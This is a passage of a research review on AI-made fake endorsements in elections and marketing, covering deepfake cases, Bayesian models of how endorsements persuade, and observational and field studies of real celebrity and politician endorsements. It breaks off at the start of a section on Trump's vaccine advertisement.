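# Synthetic endorsements from trusted figures: their effect on beliefs and the risk of AI persuasion

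## What a synthetic endorsement is and how one could change a mind

A synthetic endorsement is text, audio, an image or a video, made with artificial intelligence (AI), that falsely shows a person or group backing a candidate, policy or product. In August 2024 Donald Trump, then a candidate for US president, posted AI-made images of the singer Taylor Swift as Uncle Sam and of women in "Swifties for Trump" shirts. He wrote "I accept!", although Swift had endorsed nobody, according to the Associated Press report *Trump's post of fake Taylor Swift endorsement is his latest embrace*. Three weeks later Swift endorsed Trump's opponent, Kamala Harris, and said the fake images were one reason she made her choice public, according to DFRLab's *Fake it off* (2024).

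An endorsement is a public sign that a person or group backs a candidate, policy or product. It is a cue, meaning information about who supports something, as distinct from arguments for it. If a forged endorsement changes minds, it therefore does so mostly through what the audience already thinks of the apparent endorser, and the forger needs only an image to make use of that reputation.

### Four types of fake support

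The Swift images are a forged endorsement from a real, famous person. Such forgeries are usually deepfakes, which are AI-made audio, images or video that show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Some forge endorsements from politicians. According to *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), an AI-made video released on the day of Taiwan's 2024 election appeared to show a candidate's former rival endorsing the candidate, and it drew hundreds of thousands of views. The real person can publicly respond to such a forgery, as Swift did, which weakens it.

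An in-group endorser shares the audience's party, ethnicity or other social identity. A forger with an image or video generator can invent one on demand, and an invented person cannot deny the endorsement. Groups that want South Africa's Western Cape to secede, a cause that many people associate with the white minority, have made AI campaign material that shows non-white supporters. Wack and Parry (2025) describe the practice in *Synthetic Diversity* and test such speakers in an experiment.

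A forger can also invent a crowd. In the BBC's *Trump supporters target black voters with faked AI images* (2024), a Florida radio host describes how he and his team made a picture of Trump with his arms around a group of Black women at a party, which he posted to a Facebook page with more than a million followers. A forger can also fake a crowd with text alone. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. Some described "AIPasta", in which an operator has AI reword one message into many posts so that they look like different people's opinions. An Indian influencer said that without varied captions, people would notice that somebody had paid for the campaign.

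The remaining type is false attribution in plain text, such as an invented quotation, a fabricated post, or a line in a leaflet that names a backer who never agreed. This does not require AI, although a language model makes it faster and possible in more languages. Older methods remain common for pictures too. CoverStory's *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race* (2025) counted 35 fact checks of altered media in the 2025 Philippine midterm elections. Of these, 11 concerned deepfakes and 24 concerned lower-tech fakes such as edited clips, doctored images and fabricated posts. Some of the images showed candidates endorsing their rivals. Plain text is a useful baseline because any effect a false endorsement has in text alone does not come from realistic video.

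Much of this material is also called "softfake", though writers disagree about what the word covers. Wack and Parry take it from a 2024 article by Chowdhury, who meant any image, video or audio clip doctored to make a candidate more appealing. Daepp and colleagues reserve it for flattering content whose AI origin is obvious, such as a cartoonish picture of a prime minister with religious symbols, and *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) likewise ties the term to open and deliberate use of AI. Chowdhury's broader definition fits forged endorsements better, because Daepp and colleagues sort fakes by how they treat the person pictured, and in an endorsement that person (Swift) is not the one who gains (Trump). Pawelec and Łabuz (2026) would drop the word. They count testimonials of support, some of them from dead people, among the current uses, and argue that calling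 such things "soft" hides how well they can deceive.

Realistic fakes in a candidate's favour may be fairly rare. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, classified 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election. A little over half flattered their subject, but only about 10% of the 70 were both flattering and realistic. The sample came from a database of recorded incidents, so it is weak evidence of what a typical voter saw.

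### How researchers express an effect

The clearest evidence about endorsements comes from randomised experiments, in which a researcher decides by chance who sees the endorsement. This makes the two groups alike on average, so a later difference between them reflects the endorsement rather than existing differences between, for example, Taylor Swift's followers and other people. If 53% of those who saw the endorsement intend to vote for the candidate, compared with 50% of those who did not, the effect is 3 percentage points.

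Many studies use rating scales instead of votes, and their scales differ. To compare results, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much the answers vary. On a 100-point scale with an SD of 25, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 SD.

Chance also affects every estimate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95% of repeated studies. An interval of 1 to 5 points around the estimate of 3 points would make zero effect unlikely. An interval of −2 to 8 would leave open whether there is an effect, which is different from showing that there is none. To show that two effects are practically the same, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which checks whether they differ by less than a margin fixed in advance.

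Two differences matter most for forgeries. The endorsement premium is the effect of an endorsed message minus the effect of the same message without the endorser. The forgery gap is the effect of a genuine endorsement minus the effect of a synthetic copy of it. Whether forgery pays also depends on the cost per changed mind, which is total spending divided by the number of people whose opinion or choice changed as a result.

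### From the screen to the ballot box

A fake endorsement changes a vote or a purchase only if it reaches a person who pays attention to it, takes it as genuine, gives weight to the endorser, changes their opinion, and acts on the new opinion. Some people drop out at each step, and the losses multiply. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a fake reaches a million people and 30% of them pay attention. Half of those take it as genuine, a fifth of the believers care what this endorser thinks, 5% of that group change their opinion, and half of those act on it. The fake would then change 750 votes.

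Reach varies widely. DFRLab found that posts from the satirical account behind some of the Swift images got 1.2 million views, while most of the imitations that other users posted in reply got far fewer, often only hundreds. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* argues that fears about AI in elections are overblown, partly because it is hard to reach a target audience and hard to persuade people en masse. Better image generators do not remove either difficulty. In slides from 2004 titled *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*, the political scientist Arthur Lupia describes how a message must compete with everything else a person could look at, then with everything else in memory, and finally with habit when the person makes a choice.

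Survey experiments mostly leave out these early losses, because the researcher shows participants the endorsement and nearly all of them pay attention to it. In the invented example, a survey would estimate the effect on the 300,000 people who paid attention. Applying that estimate to all one million views would overstate the number of changed votes more than threefold.

Whether people take a fake as genuine seems to depend less on its technical quality than one might expect. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines comments on a 2024 tweet with a forged recording of Sudan's army chief. Only 10.3% of the comments touched on AI. People mostly judged the recording by its source and by how well the story around it agreed with their politics, and most distrusted it. Commenters aren't typical of an audience, but professionals reason similarly. Eve Chiu, who runs the Taiwan FactCheck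 Center, told Daepp and colleagues that she knew a video of an American member of Congress backing a Taiwanese party was false because the *New York Times*, CNN and the BBC would have reported a real statement of that kind.

BBC reporters showed a picture of Trump with Black men on a front porch to Douglas, a taxi driver in Atlanta. He believed it was real and said it strengthened his view that Trump supports the Black community. He also already thought that Trump paid more attention to the economy and immigration, the issues that worried him most, so the picture probably reinforced a leaning he already had.

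A synthetic endorsement may not always have to be believed to have an effect. Ritwick Shrivastav, an Indian political consultant, told Daepp and colleagues that his team made a candidate's image deliberately cartoonish so that viewers would know it was AI-made, and that people who understood the narrative did not care whether it was real. An obvious fake can still draw attention to a candidate or lead viewers to associate the candidate with something pleasant. But it cannot give viewers reason to believe that Taylor Swift supports Trump, so its effect, if any, is more like that of a poster than an endorsement.

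### Why an endorser has weight

Psychologists have several explanations for why a name or a face moves people, and each implies something different about which forgeries would work.

The most familiar way a synthetic endorsement could change a mind is through source credibility, which consists of expertise, trustworthiness and attractiveness. An audience listens to someone who knows the subject, who seems honest, and whom it likes or admires. Because expertise matters, a racing cyclist's endorsement carries more weight for a bicycle than for a pension fund. The audience already associates these qualities with the endorser before the message arrives, so a forger only needs to produce a likeness good enough to bring them to mind.

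An endorser who shares the audience's identity can persuade without being famous. Wack and Parry draw from social identity theory the finding that people are more willing to support a movement when they see others like them taking part. By this reasoning, an invented neighbour could persuade as well as a forged celebrity, and would be far harder to expose.

People also form one-sided attachments to singers, actors and presenters, which psychologists call parasocial relationships. After years of songs and interviews, a fan feels something close to friendship for the star. This attachment should make fans respond much more than everyone else, even on subjects the star knows nothing about. But a fan who loves Swift and dislikes Trump can resolve the conflict created by a fake endorsement by warming to Trump, cooling towards Swift, or deciding that the picture is fake. Only the first response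 helps the forger, and the second harms Swift.

Perceived social support is the explanation that applies to invented crowds. People take a position's apparent popularity as a sign that it is acceptable or likely to win. Wack and Parry cite research in which a show of social support shifted attitudes towards movements that people would otherwise find objectionable. Daepp and colleagues point to an experiment in which readers were more likely to see a true consensus in posts varied by AI than in copies of a single post.

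These accounts overlap, and a single endorsement can work in all of these ways at once. A quite different account is that the audience treats an endorsement as evidence about the candidate.

### The endorsement as evidence

Rand and Tappin, writing for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, report some experimental support for this view. In 2021 they and Adam Berinsky showed more than 5,000 American partisans their party leader's position on a policy, arguments against that position, both, or neither. The leader's position and the arguments each moved opinion, and people combined them as two separate pieces of evidence. If loyalty shut down reasoning, learning the leader's position should have made people ignore the arguments. The experiment doesn't settle why the leader's position influenced people at all, and loyalty could still be the reason.

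Political scientists worked out the logic earlier. Randall Calvert's 1985 model of political advice assumes a decision maker who wants to make the best use of imperfect advice. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, studied Californians who voted on five complicated insurance reform initiatives after campaigns that had cost over $80 million. Lupia concluded that badly informed voters could, broadly, use endorsements to vote as better-informed people did, so a lack of detailed knowledge need not make a voter incompetent. This conclusion depends on the assumption that well-informed people vote in their own interest, because the study uses their votes as the benchmark.

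In Lupia and Mathew McCubbins's formal model, a speaker who can lie tells a listener which of two options is better. Without outside safeguards, the speaker persuades only if the listener thinks that they more likely than not share interests and that the speaker may know something. Lupia and McCubbins also ran a telephone survey of 1,464 people, in which a talk show host, Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed more spending on prisons. Lupia concluded that a host had influence when people trusted him and thought he was knowledgeable, and that ideology mattered because people infer agreement from it.

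Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the size of the change. Imagine 100 candidates, of whom 50 would suit you and 50 would not, so the chance that any one of them suits you starts at 50%. An endorser backs 40 of the suitable candidates (80%) and 20 of the unsuitable ones (40%). Of the 60 endorsed candidates, 40 suit you, so your belief that an endorsed candidate suits you should rise to 67%.

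Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a forger would have produced the endorsement regardless of what the endorser thought. Half of the candidates, 25 suitable and 25 unsuitable, get an endorsement automatically. Among the rest the real endorser backs 20 suitable and 10 unsuitable ones. That makes 45 suitable candidates out of 80 with an endorsement, and your belief should rise only to 56%. In general, if *f* is the chance of forgery and the endorser backs a share *a* of suitable and *b* of unsuitable candidates, a starting belief of 50% becomes

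$$\frac{f+(1-f)a}{[f+(1-f)a]+[f+(1-f)b]}$$

The effect of an endorsement depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, and a surprising endorser can have a high ratio while endorsing hardly anyone. An endorsement from someone who backs 10% of suitable candidates and 2% of unsuitable ones raises the belief to 83%. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applies this point, which goes back to Calvert, to foreign policy. Myers argues that when an adviser with a known bias makes an unexpected recommendation, a leader learns something that a neutral adviser could not have conveyed. Swift would have been a surprising endorser of Trump because she had supported Joe Biden in 2020 and openly criticised Trump.

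The same surprise makes the endorsement fragile. The table gives the belief that a rational voter should hold after seeing each endorsement.

| Chance of forgery | Predictable endorser (80% against 40%) | Surprising endorser (10% against 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 83% |
| 5% | 65% | 68% |
| 20% | 62% | 56% |
| 50% | 56% | 52% |

Genuine endorsements from surprising figures are so rare that even a few forgeries outnumber them. Once the chance of forgery passes about 7%, an endorsement from a surprising figure is weaker evidence than one from a predictable figure. A forger therefore gains most from using an unlikely celebrity when the audience hardly suspects forgery. Chiu's test of looking for coverage elsewhere works best against these fakes.

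If forgery is certain, belief stays at 50%. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) proves a general version of this result. A sender who wants the same response whatever the truth, and who can say anything without penalty, cannot persuade a rational listener, because the sender would send the same message whether or not it was true. Real endorsers can persuade when lying would lose them their reputation, or when their interests match those of their followers. Verification also helps, since people should believe good news that nobody can fake. For a long time, a video of a politician's speech was almost impossible to fake. Cheap deepfakes have made video less reliable as verification, and an anonymous forger has no reputation to lose.

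Little also shows that a rational listener's beliefs must, on average, stay where they started. Voters who judge the rate of forgery correctly will still be wrong about individual endorsements, but no forger can raise their opinion of candidates on average. To do that, a forger needs voters who underestimate how common forgery is, such as those whose belief rises to 67% when only 56% is justified. Much of the risk depends on how many such voters there are, which is an empirical question.

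This caution also weakens genuine endorsements. A voter who cannot tell real from fake ends up at 56% after either one, so a real endorsement moves that voter by 6 percentage points instead of 17. The forgery gap is then zero, and a researcher who looked only at the gap would miss the loss. Politicians can exploit the same doubt by dismissing genuine evidence against them as fake, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend.

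An endorsement that people recognise as fake can hurt the candidate. Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013), in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, show that a rational voter may think better of a candidate after hearing something negative, a reaction that other scholars had taken as a sign of motivated reasoning. Praise can likewise make a rational voter think worse of a candidate. Suppose you are sure that an endorsement is forged, and you believe that supporters of unsuitable candidates forge endorsements three times as often as supporters of suitable ones. If you had thought there was a 50% chance that the candidate was suitable, you should now think there is a 25% chance.

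## Votes and sales after real endorsements

Some researchers have studied the effect of real endorsements without running an experiment, by looking at what voters and customers did afterwards. Their main difficulty is confounding, where something else influences both who pays attention to an endorser and how those people behave. For example, *When Celebrities Endorse Politicians* (2017) used Twitter data from the 2016 US presidential election and found that followers of the basketball player LeBron James and the singer Lady Gaga, who both backed Hillary Clinton, were more likely to follow Clinton too. The endorsements may have won Clinton followers, or the same kind of person may like all three.

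### Oprah Winfrey and Barack Obama

The best-known attempt to get around this problem is a study of talk show host Oprah Winfrey's endorsement of Barack Obama. She endorsed him on 1 May 2007, eight months before voting began in his contest with Clinton for the Democratic presidential nomination. Garthwaite and Moore (2012), in *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes*, estimated that the endorsement brought Obama about a million votes.

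Winfrey had hosted a national show since 1986 without ever endorsing a candidate, so her following had not formed around party politics. Garthwaite and Moore used sales data to estimate where her fans lived. Their first measure was the number of copies of *O, The Oprah Magazine* sold per adult in each county in 2005, before anyone publicly linked Winfrey with Obama. Their second was how sharply a book's sales rose in 87 market areas when Winfrey picked it for her televised book club. Shops in Nielsen's sales data sold about 12,000 copies of *Anna Karenina* in the three months before she chose it and 643,000 in the three months after.

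If the endorsement worked, Obama should have done better where Winfrey had more fans. Garthwaite and Moore tested this with a regression, a method that estimates how one quantity varies with another while holding others constant. In simplified form it is

$$\ln\frac{v_c}{1-v_c}=g_s+X_c\beta+\lambda M_c+u_c$$

where *v* is Obama's share of the vote in county *c* and *M* is magazine copies per adult. *X* stands for the county's characteristics, including race, sex, age, education, income and unemployment, and *u* for whatever the model leaves unexplained. The term *g* gives each state its own baseline, so the regression compares counties only with others in the same state. The number of interest is *λ*, which links the magazine to the vote.

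Across 2,610 counties, Obama's vote share was about 3 percentage points higher for each additional copy of the magazine sold per 100 adults. The magazine sold only about one copy per 100 adults nationally, so a 10% difference in circulation is a more realistic comparison. In states that held primaries, Obama's share was 0.34 percentage points higher in counties with 10% higher circulation. The book-club measure also suggested a positive effect, but the estimate was less precise.

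Garthwaite and Moore then predicted Obama's vote in every county with and without the endorsement and added up the differences. They estimated that the endorsement gained him 1,015,559 votes (95% confidence interval: 423,123 to 1,596,995), about 3% of the 33.4 million votes in the sample. Even the low end of that interval exceeds the 278,966 votes by which he beat Clinton in those counties.

### Whether the endorsement caused those votes

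The estimate is causal only if counties with many readers and counties with few would have been equally inclined towards Obama without the endorsement, after adjusting for their other characteristics. This may not be true. The magazine's readers were 89% women, and they were more likely than other Americans to be Black and to have a college degree. The regression adjusts for the number of such people in each county, but not for any attitudes that lead some of them to buy Winfrey's magazine.

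Garthwaite and Moore therefore checked whether the magazine's circulation also correlated with the results of elections that the endorsement could not have affected. The table shows the change in vote share, in percentage points, associated with one more copy per 100 adults. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Election | County results | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
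|---|---|---|---|
| Obama's share, 2008 primaries and caucuses | 2,610 | 3.0 | 1.3 to 4.7 |
| Obama's share, 2004 Illinois Senate primary | 102 | −10.9 | −40 to 18 |
| Democratic share, 2002–2006 US Senate elections | 5,020 | −6.0 | −15 to 3 |

The Illinois check is the most relevant because Obama was on the ballot, but it provides almost no evidence. Its interval is so wide that readers could have favoured Obama in 2004 several times as strongly as they did in 2008. The Senate check is more precise and makes a strong Democratic lean among readers unlikely, but it doesn't measure whether they preferred one Democrat over another.

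Garthwaite and Moore also added the circulation of *Self* and *People*, two magazines with similar readers, to their model. The estimate for Winfrey's magazine rose to about 5 points, while the estimate for *Self* was negative, at nearly 6 points below zero. They point out that *Self* had named Clinton one of America's most inspirational women and conclude that readers' existing preferences, if anything, hid part of Winfrey's effect. But the result also shows that magazine sales can track support for a candidate without a celebrity endorsement, even after all the adjustments. That weakens the case for treating the circulation of Winfrey's magazine as unrelated to politics.

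Campaign donations provide better evidence, because they allow a comparison of the same counties before and after the endorsement. Garthwaite and Moore counted donations of $200 or more in 299 large counties over the three months before and the three months after. In the quarter of counties where the magazine sold best, the weekly number of donations to Obama rose by about 0.28 more than elsewhere. Donations to the Republicans John McCain and Mitt Romney showed no significant difference, and neither did donations to Obama around a made-up endorsement date in March. Permanent differences between counties cannot explain this pattern. However, the counties with the very highest circulation were richer and had more graduates than the rest, so the pattern could reflect growing support for Obama among well-off graduates that spring.

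The turnout estimate is also hard to accept at face value. By the same method, the endorsement brought out an estimated 2.2 million extra voters, more than twice the number of votes it won for Obama. Garthwaite and Moore suggest that fans took their families along, or that people heard the endorsement as a message about the importance of voting. Counties with many of Winfrey's readers may also have been unusually interested in this contest.

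Winfrey's endorsement probably did win Obama a substantial number of votes. But the confidence interval covers only chance variation, so the true uncertainty is greater. The estimate could also be too low, because the method compares places with more and fewer fans and so misses any effect that national news coverage had equally everywhere.

Even if the figure is right, most endorsers would have much less effect. Garthwaite and Moore call it a likely upper bound for celebrities, given Winfrey's exceptional popularity. They add that a celebrity's opinion may matter most in a primary, where the candidates hold nearly the same policies. They also describe a study of newspapers by Chiang and Knight, which found that readers' politics influence whom a paper endorses, another form of confounding. The study also found that endorsements detectably influenced readers' votes when a paper departed from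 its expected choice, as the theory of surprising endorsers predicts.

### Taylor Swift and Kamala Harris

Swift endorsed Harris on Instagram on 10 September 2024, shortly after Harris's televised debate with Trump. She also posted a link to vote.gov, a federal website that explains how to register to vote. In the 24 hours that the link was up, 405,999 people used it, more than 13 times the site's usual daily traffic the week before, according to NPR's *Taylor Swift's endorsement of Kamala Harris drives voters to visit vote.gov* (2024).

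Swift almost certainly caused these visits, because the link was unique to her. Their effect on registration and voting is much less clear. Some visitors may have been too young to vote or already registered. Others may have registered after visiting but already preferred Harris, in which case Swift could have added their votes without changing their preference. The number of visitors was also small relative to her audience, at about one for every 700 of her more than 280 million followers.

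Registrations are closer to votes, but their cause is harder to establish. Vote.org, a separate non-profit site, told NPR that more than 52,000 people registered through it between Tuesday night and midday Thursday. *Colorado Voter Registration sees Swift Surges Following Harris-Trump Debate* (2024), from the Colorado Secretary of State, shows why Swift can't be credited with all such registrations. Colorado had averaged 1,604 online registrations and updates a day that month. More than 1,000 came in during the debate, which lasted nearly two hours, and another 900 in the hour after Swift's post. The hourly rate rose after her post, but it was already several times the average before it. Two days later, when Meta put a registration banner on its social networks, the state recorded almost 12,000, compared with nearly 5,000 on the day after the endorsement.

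Harris's candidacy was another cause. TargetSmart, a Democratic data firm, found large increases in registration, especially among women, in the week after Harris replaced Joe Biden in July, seven weeks before Swift's post. Swift does seem able to prompt registrations without a debate on the same evening. Fortune (2018) reported that after she first wrote about an election, in 2018, Vote.org received 155,940 visitors in a day, compared with an average of 14,078, and about 65,000 registrations over two days. Those figures don't show how many of the new registrants voted, or for whom.

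No study appears to have isolated the effect of the 2024 endorsement on vote choice, but national polls suggest that a large effect is unlikely. The Pew Research Center (2024) found the race among registered voters little changed between early September and the first week of October. *The Effects of Political Shocks on Aggregate Vote Preferences* (2025), an analysis of more than 320 surveys, covers the year's major events, including the debate. All but one of these events had very small effects on voting intentions, and independents accounted for most of the movement.

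These polls cannot separate the effect of Swift's endorsement from that of the debate, because both happened on the same evening. Within days, 76% of registered voters had heard of the endorsement (Monmouth University Polling Institute, 2024), which did not leave many people to serve as a comparison group. The polls could also miss a small effect that still matters. Half a percentage point is within the margin of error of most surveys, but it amounts to over 750,000 votes in an election with more than 150 million voters.

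Asking people whether an endorsement swayed them does not reliably measure its effect. Action News Jax's *New Yahoo News/YouGov poll* (2024) reports that 8% of Americans said the endorsement made them more likely to vote for Harris, but many of them may have planned to vote for her anyway. In 2007, 23% of Democrats told Pew that Winfrey's support made them more likely to vote for Obama, many times the share of votes that Garthwaite and Moore later attributed to her endorsement.

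### Share prices and sales

*The Economic Worth of Celebrity Endorsers* (Agrawal and Kamakura, 1995) used an event study to examine whether announcements of 110 celebrity endorsement contracts raised the companies' share prices. In an event study, researchers use how a company's shares usually move with the market to predict their return around the day of an announcement. They then subtract the prediction from the actual return and attribute the difference, called the "abnormal" return, to the news. The average abnormal return was positive but small. Later event studies have given mixed results, and some have found no significant gain, particularly for athletes below superstar level.

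Events that investors did not expect have had larger effects. *Demand Spillovers, Combative Advertising, and Celebrity Endorsements* (Garthwaite, 2014) describes research by Yermack in which clothing companies gained 1.7% on the stock market when Michelle Obama wore their products without payment. However, a share price reflects what investors expect customers to do, and investors may be wrong. If investors already expect an endorsement contract, the price will have moved before the announcement, and an event study will miss part of the effect.

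Elberse and Verleun (2012), in *The Economic Value of Celebrity Endorsements*, also studied sales, in a sample of 178 athletes and 95 firms. Sales rose by about 4% on average after an athlete signed, according to a summary in Roberto's *Advertising* (2011), and they also rose relative to competing brands. Each major victory by the athlete raised sales further, though by less with each win. In a separate analysis of 347 endorsement deals by Elberse and the research company Nielsen, the average brand's sales were 4% above the expected level six months after the deal, according to Progressive Grocer's *How Athletic Endorsements Impact CPG Sales*.

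The athletes may not have caused the 4% rise in sales. Garthwaite points out that firms choose when to advertise and whom to hire partly based on how they expect sales to go. A growing firm may spend its profits on a star, which would make the star look more effective than they are. A declining firm may hire one to stop the fall, which would make the star look less effective. Without knowing which is more common, a researcher can't tell whether 4% is too high or too low.

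One solution is to study changes the firm did not choose. Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Economic Value of Celebrity Endorsements*, compared monthly sales of Nike golf balls with the ups and downs in Tiger Woods's performance, which they treat as random. They estimate that the endorsement earned Nike an extra $103 million in profit from 2000 to 2010. This approach reduces the timing problem, but Woods's victories also put the ball on television and suggested that it was good.

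Garthwaite found another solution in Winfrey's book club. Winfrey took no payment, publishers had no say in her choices, and she announced them at irregular intervals. Sales of the chosen books did not move unusually in the eight weeks before an announcement, then rose to a peak about 6,000% above their earlier level. Half a year later, they were still about 390% higher. The *Today* show's smaller book club also increased sales, so the effect was not unique to Winfrey.

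The sales increases for Winfrey's book club choices were far larger than any effect found on votes, probably because most buyers knew little about the books beforehand, whereas Democrats had heard about Obama and Clinton for a year by the time of the 2008 primaries. Sales rose about 12,000% for chosen titles that had sold relatively poorly and 570% for those that had sold well. Winfrey mostly moved existing book buyers from one book to another and did not enlarge the market. In the eight weeks after an announcement, total sales of adult fiction were about 2% lower, although chance could explain that drop, and combined sales of mysteries, action novels and romances fell by about 5%.

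Even Winfrey's endorsements came with other publicity. Bookshops displayed her choices prominently, newspapers covered them, and she devoted a later episode of her show to each book. A forged recommendation would carry her name but get little of this publicity. Measuring the endorsement premium, the effect of the name alone, requires a randomised trial.

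## Field experiments with real endorsers

A field experiment is a randomised experiment in which people receive a message in ordinary life, on a phone or at the front door, and can ignore it. Five such trials have used real endorsers or other trusted figures. A celebrity's name clearly made people share messages more. There is much weaker evidence that endorsements changed how people voted or whether they got vaccinated.

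### A celebrity's name on a tweet

*Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2023) reports on a Twitter campaign for childhood vaccination that the researchers ran in Indonesia in 2015 and 2016. They recruited 37 celebrities, including musicians, actors and television presenters, and 9 organisations, with about 11 million followers in total. Each participant let the researchers post up to 33 messages from their account. A program chose the posting times and picked the messages at random from 550 that the Ministry of Health had approved.

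Celebrities have many followers, so a simple count of shares would mix the number of people a message reached with the effect of the celebrity's name on each of them. Alatas and colleagues could separate the two because Twitter showed who had written a retweeted message and who had retweeted it last, but nobody in between.

Suppose Ani follows a singer and Budi follows Ani. If the singer posts a message and Ani retweets it, Budi sees the singer's name. If a student posts the message, the singer retweets it and Ani then retweets it, Budi sees only the student's name and Ani's. The message passes through the singer and Ani in both cases, but in the second Budi doesn't know the singer was involved. The researchers recruited 1,032 ordinary users, mostly students, to post messages as the student does in this example, and randomly chose which route each message took.

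People in Budi's position liked or retweeted a message 72% more often when they could see the celebrity's name. If the name had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about once in 1,000 experiments (p = 0.001). The difference directly measures the endorsement premium, but only for sharing.

People like Ani chose whether to retweet, so a celebrity's name may have attracted retweets from people whose friends were more inclined to respond. To check this, the researchers also made some participants' accounts retweet messages at random. The estimated effect was slightly larger, but the sample was much smaller and the result less certain (p = 0.12).

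Ani herself knows that the singer is involved either way, but direct followers like her responded three times as often when the celebrity appeared to have written the message as when the celebrity had retweeted a student. Alatas and colleagues combine this result with the 72% to estimate how much of the celebrity effect comes from authorship. They reason that if a message gets 100 responses without a celebrity, it gets 172 when a celebrity passes it on and 300 when a celebrity writes it. Authorship then accounts for 128 of the 200 extra responses, or 64%, close to the 66% they report.

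The 66% figure is less reliable than the results used to calculate it. The calculation uses 72% as the effect of a celebrity passing on someone else's message, but Budi saw the celebrity's name only on messages that the celebrity seemed to have written. The comparison among direct followers is better evidence that authorship matters.

The celebrities had written none of these messages. They had agreed to the campaign and could veto messages but not edit them. Their followers responded to the appearance of authorship, which a forger can imitate, though usually without access to the celebrity's real account.

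Citing a medical source, such as the Ministry of Health's account, reduced retweets by 27% (p = 0.048). Alatas and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, which is that people share things partly to show they can recognise good information, and doing so takes less skill when a source is cited. Whatever the reason, a forger who has no source to cite is at no disadvantage in getting a message shared.

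People can share a message without believing or acting on it. To measure effects beyond Twitter, the researchers randomly chose half the celebrities to post in July and August 2015 and the rest to start in November. In between, they phoned 2,441 followers and compared those who had by chance received more of the messages with those who had received fewer.

Fifteen extra messages raised the share of people who recognised the campaign's hashtag by about 1.6 percentage points, from an average of 7.75%. The share who knew that Indonesia makes its own vaccines rose by about 2.5 points, from 57.5%, which mattered because of a rumour that the vaccines contained pig products. Knowledge of three other facts did not improve. Respondents reported more vaccinations among their neighbours, friends and relatives. The researchers detected no effect on vaccination of respondents' own children, but the sample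 was too small to rule out a substantial effect.

Chance could explain any of the positive results from the phone survey. When the researchers simulated the random assignment many times, the p-values for these results ranged from 0.06 to 0.19. Some of the estimates also shrank between versions of the paper. An earlier draft, *When Celebrities Speak* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2019), reported a 12% rise in knowledge about where vaccines are made, compared with 4% in the later version.

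### Endorsers on the doorstep

In *The Elements of Political Persuasion*, Dewan, Humphreys and Rubenson studied voting intentions in a May 2009 referendum in British Columbia, Canada, on whether to adopt the single transferable vote, a more proportional electoral system. Campaigners for a Yes vote went door to door, and the researchers randomly assigned what each household received.

A comparison group learned only the date of the referendum. Other households heard an argument about fairness or about accountability, received a flyer with the name and photograph of a public supporter, or got both. The campaign chose the four supporters it thought would help most:

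- David Suzuki, an environmentalist and television presenter
- Preston Manning, founder of the right-wing Reform Party
- Andrew Coyne, a journalist generally considered to be on the right
- Lorne Nystrom, a former member of parliament for the left-wing New Democratic Party

Two to four days later, interviewers who did not know what a household had received asked how people intended to vote. Seeing an endorser raised the Yes share by 6.3 percentage points (one-sided p = 0.047). The usual two-sided test, which also counts chance results in the opposite direction, would roughly double the p-value, to about 0.09. The arguments raised the Yes share by a similar amount, 5.5 points.

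The researchers compared households that received an endorser's flyer without any argument with households that had heard nothing from the Yes campaign. The 6.3-point difference could therefore come partly from meeting a campaigner who wanted a Yes vote. The published averages allow a stricter comparison, between people who heard the same argument with and without an endorser. An endorser added about 8 points among those who heard the fairness argument and nothing among those who heard the accountability argument. Each comparison involves fewer than 150 people, so an endorser's effect could be anything from zero to quite large.

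Dewan and colleagues found little evidence that it mattered which of the four people endorsed the reform, but their trial was too small to settle the question. They had planned to reach 2,592 households, but the campaign could not find enough canvassers and visited only 1,044. Interviewers obtained a voting intention from only 478 people. Between 61 and 71 people saw each endorser. The Yes share was about 13 points higher among people who saw Nystrom than among those who saw Manning, but even that gap was not statistically significant. Showing that the endorsers were practically interchangeable would have required an equivalence test and a far bigger sample.

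### A governor's recorded call

A trial in Texas used official records of votes and turnout, which avoided the problem that people may not do on election day what they tell an interviewer. Don Willett, a justice of the Texas Supreme Court, faced Steve Smith in the Republican primary in March 2006. Governor Rick Perry, who had appointed Willett the previous August, recorded an automated phone call supporting him.

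Gerber, Green and Shaw (2016), in *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?*, describe two experiments run side by side. Ballots are secret, so the researchers could observe vote choice only as totals for precincts, the small districts in which votes are counted. They assigned 815 whole precincts to receive the call and 782 to receive nothing, then compared Willett's results in the two groups. In other precincts they randomised by household, covering about 171,000 voters, and used public records to see who had voted.

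Conditions favoured the endorser, since the campaign targeted likely voters who strongly supported Perry and called them the day before the election. The message included Perry's endorsement, Willett's conservative credentials and his record as a judge. According to J-PAL's summary of the same title, the calls reached 85% of the targeted voters, mostly through answering machines. They still had no significant effect on turnout or on Willett's margin over Smith.

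This is the closest parallel to a call that uses an AI copy of a trusted person's voice. A perfect copy of Perry's voice reading the same script would sound the same to voters, so there is no reason to expect it to do better than the original.

The call may still have changed some votes. Precinct totals include people the campaign never called, which makes a small effect hard to detect. Perry's support for his own appointee was also predictable, so voters learned little about Willett from it. A forger could have made Perry appear to back Smith, which would have surprised voters who believed the call. The Texas trial did not test how voters respond to such an unexpected endorsement.

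### Trump's advertisement for vaccines

Donald Trump's endorsement of COVID-19 vaccines was surprising, and a surprising endorsement should carry more information than a predictable one. In October 2021 most unvaccinated American adults were Republicans, and Trump had done little to publicise his support for the vaccines since leaving office.

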